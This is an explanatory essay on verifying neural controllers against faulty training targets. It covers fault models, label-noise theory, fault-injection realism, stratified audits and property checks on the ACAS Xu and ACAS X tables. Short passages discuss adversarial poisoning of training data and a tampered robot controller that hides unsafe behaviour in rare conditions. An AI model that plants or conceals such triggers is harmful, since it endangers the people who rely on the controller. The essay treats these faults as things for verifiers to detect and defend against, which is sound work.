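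When there are only two commands, the majority takes the place of the average. Suppose each target is swapped independently with probability η, and a rule gives the wrong command in a fraction R of states. The rule is then expected to disagree with a fraction (1 − η)R + η(1 − R) = η + (1 − 2η)R of the recorded targets. As long as η is below one half, a rule with fewer real errors also has fewer expected disagreements. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, calls this result central to the study of random label noise. At η = 0.2, rules with real error rates of 1% and 10% disagree with the data 20.6% and 26% of the time. The swaps shrink the gap between the two rules from 9 to 5.4 percentage points, so telling them apart takes roughly 2.8 times as many examples.

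Suppose the braking car has 10,000 training examples, spread evenly over speeds up to 30 m/s and distances up to 100 metres. The wrong deceleration affects about 1,125 of them, which is every example in the band, so there are no correct targets there to offset the wrong ones. If the same number of faults were scattered at random, only about 127 would fall in the band. Nearly 90% of the targets there would still be correct, and the best-fitting rule would brake at close to the right distance.

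Far fewer faults can cause a crash if they lie close together. The band contains about 210 examples between 28 and 30 m/s. If 106 of these are wrong and evenly spread through that part of the band, "hold" outnumbers "brake" there. A car at 29 m/s would then start braking at about 58 metres instead of 89 and hit the obstacle at 16 m/s. These 106 faults make up 1.1% of the data. In this calculation, ten times as many random faults do not cause a crash.

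Experiments on classifiers show the same pattern. Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, trained small networks on artificial data with up to ten classes. When they spread wrong labels evenly over states and classes, accuracy on clean test data stayed high until the share of wrong labels reached a tipping point. In theory, the tipping point is (c − 1)/c for c classes, which is 90% for ten classes and 50% for two. When they concentrated the wrong labels on the easiest examples to classify, far from any true boundary between classes, accuracy fell significantly at 10% to 20%. These faults created new boundaries where the correct answer had been clear. But test accuracy counts every state equally, so it can't show what happens when a controller visits some states far more often than others.

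In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate recorded commands for three simulated robots after changing 30% of the commands, either at random or in the direction that a separate model predicted would do most harm. A score of 0 matches the performance of random commands, and 100 matches that of an expert. The first column comes from runs in which they corrupted only the rewards, which imitation does not use.

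| Robot | Correct commands | 30% changed at random | 30% changed to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 35.8 | 36.2 | 14.0 |
| Walker2d | 16.0 | 18.1 | 5.4 |
| Hopper | 19.5 | 22.8 | 15.5 |

Random changes did not visibly lower performance, while chosen ones lowered it by between a fifth and two thirds. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a chosen change tends to use the full permitted size, while a random one uses only half of it on average. The networks also performed poorly with correct commands, so random faults could do little further damage. The harmful changes were chosen for their direction, so the experiment supports the claim about consistent errors more than the one about regions.

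Lechner and colleagues built a person-following robot that offers weak evidence about regions. A stricter training method lowered the validation accuracy of its gesture-recognition network from 98.4% to 92.8%, but the number of misread gestures in operation stayed at two. A similar drop in its steering network, from 84.7% to 76.8%, made the robot fail two of seven driving tests, and only while it was moving forward. The evidence is weak because the training method, not wrong targets, caused these errors, and because the two networks do different jobs.

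Random faults can do damage where data is sparse, because there are few examples to average. With 20% of targets swapped, the chance that wrong targets form the majority is about 0.04% among 25 nearby examples, but 10% among three. Emergency manoeuvres are often the rarest part of a dataset. A large network may also memorise single faults instead of averaging them out. For the braking car, one wrong "hold" command delays braking until the next command, but one wrong "brake" command on an open road stops the car, because the first "brake" command is final.

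Random faults can also spread through a recording. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), models learned to solve arithmetic problems from step-by-step solutions in which one random fault corrupted all the steps that followed. Imitation got worse once the solutions were so long that most contained a fault. If each step has a 1% chance of a fault, 37% of 100-step recordings have no faults, but only 5% of 300-step recordings do. A little noise helped in some intermediate cases, possibly because it exposed the learner to states that a perfect expert never reaches.

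*PAVE* (2026) tested label errors in training data for a robot that handles objects, randomly reversing some of the labels that an automatic critic had given to recorded attempts. Reversing 10% of them lowered the success rate on one benchmark from 87.0% to 83.8%, and reversing 20% lowered it to 82.7%. These drops were modest, probably in part because the human demonstrations in the training data remained correct. *PAVE* treats systematic errors in rare recovery states as a separate risk that calls for a targeted audit.

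### Probabilistic, bounded and worst-case models

A probabilistic fault model assigns a probability to each fault. In the simplest version, each target is wrong independently with probability η. Under this model, a verifier can conclude that training on enough examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a controller with an error rate below ε. This conclusion depends on two assumptions: that some rule available to the learner is correct everywhere, and that training finds the rule that disagrees with the fewest training targets, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The error rate is also an average over states, so a controller with an error rate of 1% could make all of its errors during emergency stops.

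Massart noise is a more realistic version in which the probability η(s) depends on the state, for example because some situations are harder to label. Diochnos requires η(s) to stay below some bound under one half in every state. The braking car's data breaks this condition because η(s) = 1 inside the band, even though only 11% of all its targets are wrong. A low overall fault rate is therefore not enough to apply these results.

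A bounded model limits the size of every fault without assigning probabilities. If no target differs from the correct command by more than b, and the network never differs from the target by more than ε, the network is always within ε + b of the correct command. This sum can replace ε in the formula of Alsmeier and colleagues for how far a copying error can displace the plant. With the earlier illustrative values and b = 0.1, the bound doubles to 0.10 after one step and about 1.6 after ten. The bound holds for every combination of faults within the limit, including perfectly correlated ones, but it is no longer guaranteed if even one target's error exceeds b.

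A worst-case model limits only the number of faults and assumes that an adversary chooses the examples and their wrong targets. This model suits deliberate corruption, because an attacker has no reason to spread faults evenly. Diochnos makes the same distinction between noise, which affects examples at random, and poisoning, in which an attacker with a budget chooses which examples to corrupt. If the examples are selected at random, an adversary who decides which of their labels to swap makes learning no harder than it would be if all of those labels were swapped. But if the adversary also selects the examples, a fairly modest budget can produce a catastrophically bad rule.

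Rare states are especially exposed if an adversary can replace whole examples, including their states. Diochnos presents a proof by Kearns and Li that no learning method can guarantee an error rate below ε against such an adversary if the share of replaced examples is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Suppose one state makes up 1% of the correct data, and the adversary replaces 0.99% of all examples with that state and the wrong command. The correct and wrong commands then appear equally often for that state. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the two commands stay equally frequent.

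Deliberate faults can also stay hidden in operation. In 2026, researchers showed in simulation that a wheeled robot with a tampered neural controller could drive normally but behave unsafely under rare conditions. A worst-case fault model has to allow for training targets that have the same effect, although the tampering in that study was not in the targets. Under such a model, the verifier can often conclude very little from the data alone, since even a small budget may be enough to control what the network learns in a rare state.

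### A fault model for the braking controller

The table below is a complete fault model for the 10,000 braking examples. The correct command is "brake" if d ≤ v²/(2a) + 5 and "hold" otherwise, where a is the car's true deceleration. The verifier's only information about a is that it lies between 5 and 8 m/s² and that the labelling program uses 8. The other limits are illustrative, and a real fault model would need evidence for each.

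| | Wrong deceleration | Random swaps | Missing examples | Deliberate changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | "brake" becomes "hold" | either command becomes the other | example absent | either command becomes the other |
| States affected | v²/16 + 5 < d ≤ v²/(2a) + 5 | all | speeds above 25 m/s | any, chosen by the attacker |
| Size | braking starts v²/(2a) − v²/16 metres late, at most 33.75 m | one wrong command per example | no wrong command | one wrong command per example |
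| Frequency | every example in the region, up to 11% of the data | each example independently, with probability up to 2% | up to half of the examples in the region | up to 200 examples |
| Type of model | bounded | probabilistic | bounded | worst-case |

A fault model should also include the reason for each exclusion. This one excludes time misalignment and failed optimiser outputs because the program calculates each target from its own state with a simple formula. It excludes a complete reversal of "brake" and "hold" because the first test drive would reveal it.

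The columns require different checks. For the wrong deceleration, a check has to include speeds above about 11.5 m/s and a deceleration of 5 m/s². Missing examples make random swaps more dangerous above 25 m/s, because fewer correct targets remain to outnumber the swapped ones. With 200 deliberate changes, an attacker could make "hold" the majority target throughout the band at all speeds above 26 m/s, or between 15 and 23 m/s. A check that covers only one of these ranges would miss an attack on the other.

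## Showing that a fault model is representative

Most of the limits in the braking controller's fault model are only illustrative. If a verifier tests a real controller against invented faults, good results may mean only that those faults were easy to detect. The verifier needs evidence that the modelled kinds of fault occur in practice, about as often and in the same places as the model assumes, and that injecting them changes the controller's behaviour as real faults would.

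These three claims need separate evidence. An engineer who remembers a data-sheet mistake from an earlier project knows that such mistakes happen, but not how often. Counting wrong targets gives a rate, but random swaps at the same rate may do different damage, as they would for the braking car.

### Lessons from software fault injection

The idea of a representative fault model comes from software fault injection, in which engineers put mistakes into a program to see how the rest of the system responds. Christmansson and Chillarege (1996) chose which faults to inject using records of faults found in one release of a large IBM operating system. In *Field Studies on Resilience*, Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues describe a later study of 668 faults, taken from fixes that the developers of twelve open-source programs published after release.

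The two studies found similar proportions of each kind of fault. Faults that required rewriting a procedure made up 40% of the open-source faults and 43% of the IBM faults. Missing or incorrect checks on data and conditions made up 25% and 17%. Duraes and colleagues take this as a sign that the proportions hold for programs in general. But individual programs varied widely. Among those with more than 50 faults, the share of checking faults ranged from 8% in an interpreter for adventure games to 45% in a text editor. An average over many programs can therefore differ greatly from the proportions in any one of them, and the same is probably true of datasets.

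In 64% of cases, the fault was something missing from the code, such as a condition the programmer forgot. Programs that generate training targets may well have similar omissions. However, the study assumed that every program's specification was correct, so it excluded mistakes in the specification, which are the closest parallel to target faults.

To be representative, a fault model must match real faults in location as well as type. Natella's doctoral thesis on software fault injection examined an established technique that takes its fault types from field data and injects them wherever the code has a suitable structure. In more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems, the existing tests consistently detected up to 72% of the injected faults. *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* concludes that the detected faults do not represent those that remain in software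 after testing. The share varies by system and method. *Representativeness Analysis of Injected Software Faults in Complex Software* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2010) puts it at 15% for a database system.

The developers of a neural controller have usually checked the dataset before handing it to the verifier, so they have probably already removed the obvious faults. A fault model full of such faults, such as a complete reversal of "brake" and "hold", would make the verifier's checks look better than they are.

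### Kinds of fault that developers report

In *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) compiled a list of the faults that occur when people build neural networks. They read 1,059 discussions, bug reports and code changes from Stack Overflow and GitHub, of which 149 described faults specific to deep learning. Interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners added 226 more. The team grouped all 375 faults into 92 types, then asked 21 other developers which categories they had encountered.

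Problems with training data came up far more often in the interviews than in the online material. Wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once online, and too little training data came up 14 times in the interviews and never online. Humbatova and colleagues explain that people can't usually solve training problems by posting a question or opening a bug report. In the survey, 95% of participants had encountered problems with training data, a higher share than for any other category. A fault model based only on public bug reports would therefore miss most of the faults it is meant to cover.

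The taxonomy is good evidence that wrong targets occur, but how often people mention a fault doesn't show what share of the targets is wrong. The taxonomy also has only one entry for wrong labels, so it can't show whether a constant offset is more common than, say, a time misalignment.

Humbatova and colleagues also compared their list with the artificial faults that two research groups had proposed in 2018 for testing neural networks. Only 6 of the 92 types had a matching artificial fault. Four of those six, including wrong labels, concerned training data. Artificial faults that alter a trained network matched none of the 92 types. Later tools imitate more of the 92 types. One of these tools, DeepCrime, has 24 kinds of artificial fault, derived from studies of real ones.

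### Comparing artificial faults with real ones

An artificial fault may affect a network differently from a real fault of the same name. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) tested this on 86 real faults in classifiers: 67 faults in the training program, such as an unsuitable loss function, and 19 in the training data. ("Mutant" is the software-testing term for a program or network with an artificial fault.)

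For each real fault, the researchers started from a corrected version of the program or data and used two tools to create artificial faults. DeepCrime changed the data or program and retrained the network, while DeepMutation++ altered the network after training. Because training is partly random, the researchers trained the corrected, faulty and DeepCrime versions five times each.

A test input detects a fault if the original network classifies it correctly and the faulty one doesn't. Let p(t) be the share of trained copies in which input t detects the artificial fault, and q(t) the corresponding share for the real fault. Ahmed and colleagues calculate two measures, adding over all test inputs:

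coupling = Σ min(p(t), q(t)) / Σ p(t)

similarity = Σ min(p(t), q(t)) / Σ max(p(t), q(t))

Both measures range from 0 to 1. If coupling is 1, every input that detects the artificial fault detects the real one at least as reliably. If similarity is 1, every input detects both faults equally reliably.

The braking car illustrates the difference. The real fault is an assumed deceleration of 8 m/s² instead of 5. The table compares this fault with two artificial ones, which assume 6.5 and 4 m/s², in five test states. The networks reproduce their targets exactly, so every p(t) and q(t) is either 0 or 1.

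| Test state | Correct command | Real fault (8 m/s²) | Artificial fault (6.5 m/s²) | Artificial fault (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s, 33 m | brake | hold | brake | brake |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | brake | hold | hold | brake |
| 20 m/s, 50 m | hold | hold | hold | brake |
| 30 m/s, 70 m | brake | hold | brake | brake |
| 30 m/s, 80 m | brake | hold | hold | brake |

Two states detect the artificial fault of 6.5, and both also detect the real fault, so coupling is 2/2 = 1. Four states detect the real fault, so similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. Any selection of these states that detects the artificial fault of 6.5 will also detect the real fault of 8. The artificial fault of 4 makes the car brake too early, and the only state that detects it doesn't detect the real fault. Both measures are 0, so detecting this artificial fault is no evidence that the check would detect the real one.

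In the study, artificial faults introduced before training were closer to the real ones than those introduced afterwards. The faults introduced before training had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 real faults and the highest median similarity for 64, with ties counted in their favour. Most kinds had a median coupling above 0.5, and the best reached about 0.6. Median similarity was much lower, between 0.15 and 0.25, because the artificial faults typically reproduced only part of what the real faults did. Altering a trained network produces less realistic faults, but earlier studies found it around 60 to 150 times faster than retraining.

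The 19 data faults had lower values on both measures than the program faults. Their similarity stayed below 0.4, while some artificial program faults came close to 1. Ahmed and colleagues explain that these data faults are missing values, outliers, duplicates and inconsistencies, which existing tools can only partly imitate. A tool that changes a trained network's weights has no connection to such flaws. An explicit mistake in a program, such as a wrong loss function, is easier to imitate.

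The reference data may be another reason. CleanML, the collection of data faults, has no definitive corrected version, so the researchers applied every relevant cleaning method and kept the version that produced the best-performing network. If errors remained in that version, the comparison measured only part of the real fault. Many of the faults also concern the inputs or the selection of examples, so the results for data faults don't apply directly to wrong targets.

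### How real the recorded faults are

The study of artificial faults also depends on whether its "real" faults are realistic. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (2026, first released in 2024), Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues checked five public collections of faults against their original sources. They checked whether the faulty code, the correction and the training data each matched the source, and whether the data was realistic. Of the 305 faults they could assess, only 47 (15.4%) met all four conditions.

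| Collection | Faults assessed | Faults that met all four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| TFBugs2018 | 21 | 4 |
| DeepLocalize | 38 | 11 |
| DeepFD | 36 | 2 |
| Defects4ML | 68 | 29 |
| SFData | 142 | 1 |

One case began with a Stack Overflow question about a network that was meant to predict the toxicity of phenols but returned zero whenever the correct value was negative. The benchmark's version of the case used the correct values listed in the question, arranged in eight columns, as training data instead of the original toxicity data. It included none of the original network's inputs.

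Jahangirova and colleagues then tried to reproduce 90 faults, including some from SFData that met only the two conditions on code. They reproduced 49, and 46 of those gave stable results over 20 runs. Only 20% of the 305 faults had an artificial equivalent in DeepCrime for every part. One difficulty is that 38% of the faults combined several mistakes, whereas existing tools inject one at a time.

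All 67 program faults in Ahmed and colleagues' study come from DeepLocalize, DeepFD and Defects4ML. Jahangirova and colleagues assessed 142 faults from these three collections, and 42 (30%) met all four conditions. The two teams selected faults differently, so the proportion among the 67 may be higher or lower. Jahangirova and colleagues left out CleanML because it had no pairs of faulty and corrected datasets. The measured similarity between artificial and real faults is therefore less certain than it appears from the numbers.

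### What remains unsupported for controllers

None of these studies is about neural controllers. Ahmed and colleagues included only classifiers. About 15% of the faults in the collections that Jahangirova and colleagues examined involved predicting a numerical value, as a controller does when it sets a steering angle or an acceleration.

The studies therefore don't show how many targets in a control dataset are likely to be wrong, or in which states. They also don't show that artificial target faults have the same effect as real ones once the controller is connected to a plant. Two faults can cause the same wrong command in a test state but have different consequences over time. Suppose one network wrongly commands "hold" at 20 m/s only when the obstacle is between 39 and 41 metres away, while another does so from 45 metres down to 30. A test at 40 metres detects both faults. But the car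 with the first network has already started braking at 45 metres and stops safely, while the car with the second hits the obstacle.

### Auditing a sample of the targets

An auditor can estimate fault rates by checking a sample of the controller's own training targets. For example, the auditor might draw 500 commands at random from a dataset of 100,000 recorded driving commands and work out the correct command for each from an independent reference, meaning a source with a different origin from the targets. A target counts as wrong if it differs from the reference by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

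If 6 of the 500 are wrong, the estimated rate is 1.2%. The exact 95% interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from this estimate. Its upper end is the rate p at which the auditor would have only a 2.5% chance of finding six errors or fewer:

Σᵢ₌₀⁶ C(500, i) pⁱ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.025

Here C(500, i) is the number of ways to choose i targets from 500. Solving the equation gives an upper end of about 2.6%. The lower end, about 0.4%, is the error rate that would give a 2.5% chance of finding six or more errors. The dataset could therefore plausibly contain from about 400 to 2,600 wrong targets.

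The interval accounts for sampling error, but not for mistakes in the reference. If an auditor checked 500 of the braking car's original targets against the labelling program's own formula, they would find no errors and the interval would run from 0% to 0.7%, even though the true rate is about 11%.

The auditor next classifies the errors. Suppose four of the six are isolated slips during steady driving, and the other two are commands recorded two steps late during ordinary braking. The interval for time misalignment is then 0.05% to 1.4%. A kind of fault that doesn't appear in the sample could still have a rate as high as 0.7%, or about 700 targets in the full dataset. That would be enough to corrupt most of the commands in a rare manoeuvre.

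An audit should therefore use a stratified sample, in which the auditor divides the dataset into regions and decides how many targets to draw from each. The table compares the first sample, which happens to match the regions' shares of the data, with an illustrative stratified sample of the same size.

| Region | Targets in dataset | Wrong in first sample | 95% interval | Wrong in stratified sample | 95% interval |
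|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady driving | 80,000 | 4 of 400 | 0.3% to 2.5% | 2 of 200 | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| Ordinary braking | 19,000 | 2 of 95 | 0.3% to 7.4% | 3 of 150 | 0.4% to 5.7% |
| Emergency braking | 1,000 | 0 of 5 | 0% to 52% | 9 of 150 | 2.8% to 11.1% |

The first sample contains no errors in emergency braking, but it includes only five targets from that region, so up to half of the commands there could be wrong. The stratified sample narrows the estimated error rate to between 2.8% and 11.1%. If the region contained only a few hundred targets, the auditor could check them all and remove the sampling uncertainty.

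To estimate the overall rate from a stratified sample, the auditor has to weight each region's error rate by the region's share of the dataset, which gives 0.80 × 1% + 0.19 × 2% + 0.01 × 6% = 1.24%. Dividing the 14 errors by 500 would give 2.8%, which is too high because the sample overrepresents emergency manoeuvres. With three separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses its region's true rate can be as high as 15%. Using a 98.3% interval for each region would keep that chance to 5%.

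Checking 50 commands in each of 10 recordings saves time, but it gives a less precise estimate than checking 500 commands drawn independently, because a clock error usually affects a whole recording. If errors within a recording have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.2 = 10.8. The 500 commands then provide about as much information as 46 drawn independently.

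An audit can also help show whether injected faults behave like real ones. The auditor could correct every target in a small region, then train several controllers on the original data and several on the corrected data. Simulations from the same starting states would show where the real faults cause unsafe runs. The auditor could then add artificial faults to the corrected data and repeat the training and simulations. Ahmed and colleagues' formulas would give the coupling and similarity, with starting states replacing test inputs and unsafe runs replacing wrong classifications. The result would still depend on the plant model, and faults that caused no unsafe runs could not be compared.

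### Faults that no one has recorded

One objection to this is that past faults don't predict new ones. For example, a 1994 IEEE standard for classifying software problems included a detailed list of fault types. Natella points out that no one could guarantee that the list was complete, and that many of its types applied only to particular technologies. The 2010 revision dropped the list.

Records of past faults can also omit whole categories. Duraes and colleagues left out timing faults because their data had no information on them. The fault-injection technique that Natella examined also omitted timing faults, partly because they were poorly documented. In a test on an air traffic control system, the injected faults left 35% of the system's states untested. A new method designed for timing faults reduced this to 5%.

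The objection is weaker against an audit of the controller's own data, because the auditor doesn't need to predict which faults occurred. If the reference is sound, a wrong target counts as an error whatever caused it. But sampling can't reveal missing examples, and the result applies only to the sampled dataset. Data collected after a change of sensor, labelling program or driver needs a new audit.

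A worst-case fault model covers another part of the gap, because it needs only a limit on the number of faults, whatever their cause. But it is pessimistic about where those faults are. Suppose the engineer corrects the deceleration in the 10,000 braking examples, and an audit then finds 6 errors in 500. The upper limit on the error rate is 2.6%, which allows for about 260 wrong targets. If these were scattered at random, the car would not brake too late again, because too few of them would fall in the band where it did so before. But a worst-case model has to allow for all of them being in that band, where 106 were enough to cause the crash at 29 m/s.

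An audit of 347 targets with no errors would bring the upper limit just below 106. Even that would not rule out a crash, because an attacker could concentrate faults in a narrower range of speeds. The band contains only about 55 examples between 29.5 and 30 m/s, so 28 faults would form a majority there. If the network could learn such a narrow exception, the auditor would need to check about 1,300 targets and find no errors to rule out this case, and more for an even narrower range.

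## Checking the training targets directly

An auditor works through a sample of the targets, but a program can check all of them before anyone trains a network. If the check fails, the fault is in the targets or in the check itself, because there is no network yet. The program has to compare the targets with something, such as a safety property, the plant's behaviour over time, a second calculation or the targets of neighbouring states. It can find a fault only if what it compares the targets with doesn't contain the same fault.

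### Testing a safety property on every target

A safety property for targets consists of a precondition, which selects states, and a required result. For the braking car, the precondition could be that the obstacle is within the stopping distance, d ≤ v²/(2a), and the required result could be "brake". The program then looks for examples that meet the precondition but have the target "hold".

With the measured deceleration of 5 m/s², the program finds about 750 wrong targets among the 10,000 examples, all at speeds above about 11.5 m/s and where v²/16 + 5 < d ≤ v²/10. The other 375 or so wrong targets pass because the property leaves out the 5-metre margin. If the engineer takes the deceleration of 8 m/s² from the same data sheet as before, the precondition shrinks to d ≤ v²/16 and the program finds none.

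The property also doesn't catch mistakes in the other direction, such as an unnecessary "brake" on an open road. For those, the engineer needs another property, for instance that the target must be "hold" if the obstacle is more than 20 metres beyond the stopping distance. When neither precondition holds, either command passes.

A property can also pass because no examples meet its precondition. If a table contains 39 headings spread evenly from −180 to 180 degrees, they are about 9.5 degrees apart, so the range in a property about a 5-degree range may contain none of them. The program should therefore report how many examples it tested.

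### The ACAS Xu tables as decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues applied this kind of check to the tables of ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They first converted the tables into binary decision diagrams, which represent a yes-or-no function of a string of bits as a series of tests on single bits. For example, a diagram for "(x and y) or (y and z)" can test y first. If y is 0, the answer is no. Otherwise the diagram tests x, and it tests z only if x is 0. This diagram contains three tests, while a full decision tree would contain seven. Large diagrams save space in the same way, by skipping irrelevant bits and storing identical parts once.

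Each ACAS Xu table has 10 × 41 × 39 × 39 × 12 × 12 = 89,799,840 states, one for each combination of grid values for τ, distance, two angles and two speeds. Boniol and colleagues gave every state a 30-bit code in which neighbouring grid values differ by one bit. For each of the five advisories, they built a diagram that returns true for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. They confirmed that no state belonged to two advisories and that the diagrams matched the table in every state. The order of the bits greatly affects a diagram's size. For the table used after a "strong right" advisory, reordering them cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

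The encoding is exact, so it preserves any mistakes in the table, and a property that fails on the diagram also fails on the table. To test a property, Boniol and colleagues combine three conditions:

system ∧ precondition ∧ ¬(required result)

The system condition links each state to its advisory. Any state that satisfies all three conditions is a counterexample, and if there are none, the property holds at every grid point. One property requires a turn when the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet directly ahead and approaching fast. The test found no state in that region with a clear-of-conflict advisory in any of the five tables.

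Boniol and colleagues tested the ten properties that Katz and colleagues had used for the networks in *Reluplex*. Properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed on at least one table. They found all of the counterexamples in the original tables too. They also tested a new property that relates two inputs to each other and requires the advisory to be clear-of-conflict when an intruder is behind the ownship and no faster. This property held in all five tables.

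Such tests do not require decision diagrams. Boniol and colleagues visited every table entry when they compared the diagrams with the tables, even though they call verification on the tables themselves computationally prohibitive. A program could test a property in the same pass, and it would have access to the scores, which the diagrams leave out.

### Do the tables contradict the network proofs?

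Boniol and colleagues conclude that several properties verified on the networks do not hold in the tables, which would be surprising because the networks are supposed to imitate the tables. The original results support this conclusion much less than the count of four failures suggests. In the table below, each lookup table is named after the previous advisory it applies to.

| Property | Requirement | Lookup tables where it failed | Result of Katz and colleagues on the networks |
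|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for a distant, much slower intruder, the score of clear-of-conflict is at most 1,500 | clear-of-conflict, strong left, strong right | proved on 41 of 45, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | in the same states, clear-of-conflict does not have the worst score | clear-of-conflict, strong left, strong right | violated on 35 of 36, proved on 1 |
| 5 | for a near intruder approaching from the left, the advisory is strong right | weak right, strong right | proved on the only network tested (previous advisory clear-of-conflict, τ = 0) |
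| 7 | with large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | weak left, weak right | timed out on the only network tested (previous advisory clear-of-conflict, τ = 100) |

Property 7 was not proved on any network. Property 5 was proved only where the previous advisory was clear-of-conflict, and the table for that advisory also satisfies it. The tables that violate property 5 are ones whose networks Katz and colleagues did not test on it.

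Property 2 had already failed on nearly all of the 36 networks tested, all of which were for previous advisories other than clear-of-conflict. Katz and colleagues judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

A real contradiction is possible only for property 1. The three tables where it failed correspond to 27 networks, and it has been proved for at least 23 of those. But the property limits a score, and the diagrams contain no scores. Suppose clear-of-conflict has a score of 1,000, weak left 990 and the other advisories 1,200, where the lowest score is best. The advisory is then weak left, but properties 1 and 2 both hold. Neither property can be tested using a diagram that stores only "weak left".

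Boniol and colleagues must therefore have tested something else, but their paper doesn't explain how they restated these two properties. Both have the same results on all five tables, as we would expect if each had been restated as "the advisory is clear-of-conflict". That requirement is stricter than property 2, and a table could violate it while satisfying property 1. Testing the original inequality on the stored scores would show whether the tables satisfy it.

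If the restatement was indeed "the advisory is clear-of-conflict", there is a mismatch in the opposite direction. The weak-left and weak-right tables passed property 2, so clear-of-conflict has the best score at every grid point in the property's region. Yet in at least 17 of the 18 corresponding networks, clear-of-conflict has the worst score at some state in that region. Those states may lie between grid points, the networks may approximate the tables badly, or they may have been trained on different tables.

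The last possibility is serious. The 2026 tables have ten values of τ instead of nine, and about 449 million states in total, compared with 120 million in the table that Julian and colleagues used for training. To describe the tables, the 2026 paper cites a December 2020 standard from EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics. Katz and colleagues had tested the networks more than three years earlier. The 2026 paper doesn't establish that its tables are the ones the networks were trained on, and the differences make this unlikely.

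Property 8 is the clearest case of a fault in the network rather than in its training data. It requires that after a "weak left" advisory, when the intruder is behind and vertical separation is large, the next advisory is weak left or clear-of-conflict. Katz and colleagues found a counterexample in the one network they tested, reported that the network disagreed with the lookup table there, and planned to retrain it. The 2026 weak-left table satisfies the property.

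Boniol and colleagues also measured how often five of the networks, the first for each previous advisory, choose the same advisory as the table.

| Previous advisory | Agreement where the table advises no turn | Agreement where it advises a turn |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-of-conflict | 97.8% | 57.4% |
| Weak left | 96.6% | 70.0% |
| Weak right | 92.3% | 68.5% |
| Strong left | 98.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong right | 98.2% | 59.9% |

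(The paper numbers the networks from 1 to 5. The names here assume the order that Katz and colleagues use.)

An overall average would hide the difference between the columns. If 90% of states needed no turn, the network in the top row would agree with its table in 0.9 × 97.8 + 0.1 × 57.4 = 93.8% of all states. Some of the disagreements could come from changes to the tables since training, rather than from training errors. The paper also doesn't say whether each network was compared with its table only on states for its own value of τ. If not, many disagreements would come from states that the network was never meant to handle. The figures also count "weak right" instead of "strong right" the same as a turn in the wrong direction.

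Even a genuine violation would not prove that a table is wrong. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the ground truth should be the exact logic of the tables or the higher-level specifications of what people expect of the system. Katz and colleagues wrote Property 5, for example, for an aircraft with no turn advisory in force. An aircraft that is already turning right may not need a stronger turn, so a violation in the weak-right table could be correct, or it could be a dangerously slow response. Telling which requires working out what happens to the two aircraft after each advisory.

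### Comparing a table with provably safe regions

In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) directly checked a table in the version of ACAS X for airliners. That version gives vertical advisories, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not climb", to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The study involved no neural network, but its method would work for any table used as a source of training targets.

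For each advisory, the researchers derived a safe region, the set of positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near mid-air collision. Suppose the ownship climbs at rate v relative to the intruder and receives an advisory to climb at w or more, where w is greater than v. It must accelerate upwards at a or more until it reaches w. The lowest path it may take has a height, t seconds later, of

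vt + at²/2, until it reaches the rate w

wt − (w − v)²/(2a), from then on

The intruder is in the safe region if it is more than 100 feet below this path whenever the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally. Any steeper climb increases the separation.

Suppose both aircraft fly level at the same height and approach each other head-on at 500 feet per second. The advisory is to climb at 25 feet per second, and the pilot immediately accelerates at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. Once the aircraft reaches that climb rate, it has risen about 25t − 39 feet after t seconds, which passes 100 feet at roughly 5.6 seconds. The advisory is therefore safe if the aircraft start at least 3,300 feet apart.

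Jeannin and colleagues used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no near mid-air collision can occur if every advisory respects its safe region. The proof treats acceleration, delay and climb rate as symbols, so it doesn't have to be repeated when the table changes. A program then compared the safe regions with the advisory at each of the table's 648,591,384,375 grid points.

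It counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory fell outside its safe region and another advisory would have been safe. Without the second condition, the count would include states where a collision is already unavoidable, such as a braking car that is 30 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. Assuming that pilots take three seconds to react, about 15 billion states (2.3%) were counterexamples. In the other 97.7%, either the table's advisory was safe or no advisory was.

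One counterexample exposed a real fault in the table. The ownship is climbing at 50 feet per second, and an intruder 1,200 feet above it is descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would reach the same height after 12 seconds, while still more than 1,800 feet apart. But the table's advisory is "do not climb". The ownship levels off after climbing about 155 feet, and the intruder descends to that height after about 21 seconds, just as the two aircraft meet. Jeannin and colleagues traced the advisory largely to inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers then began to improve those estimates.

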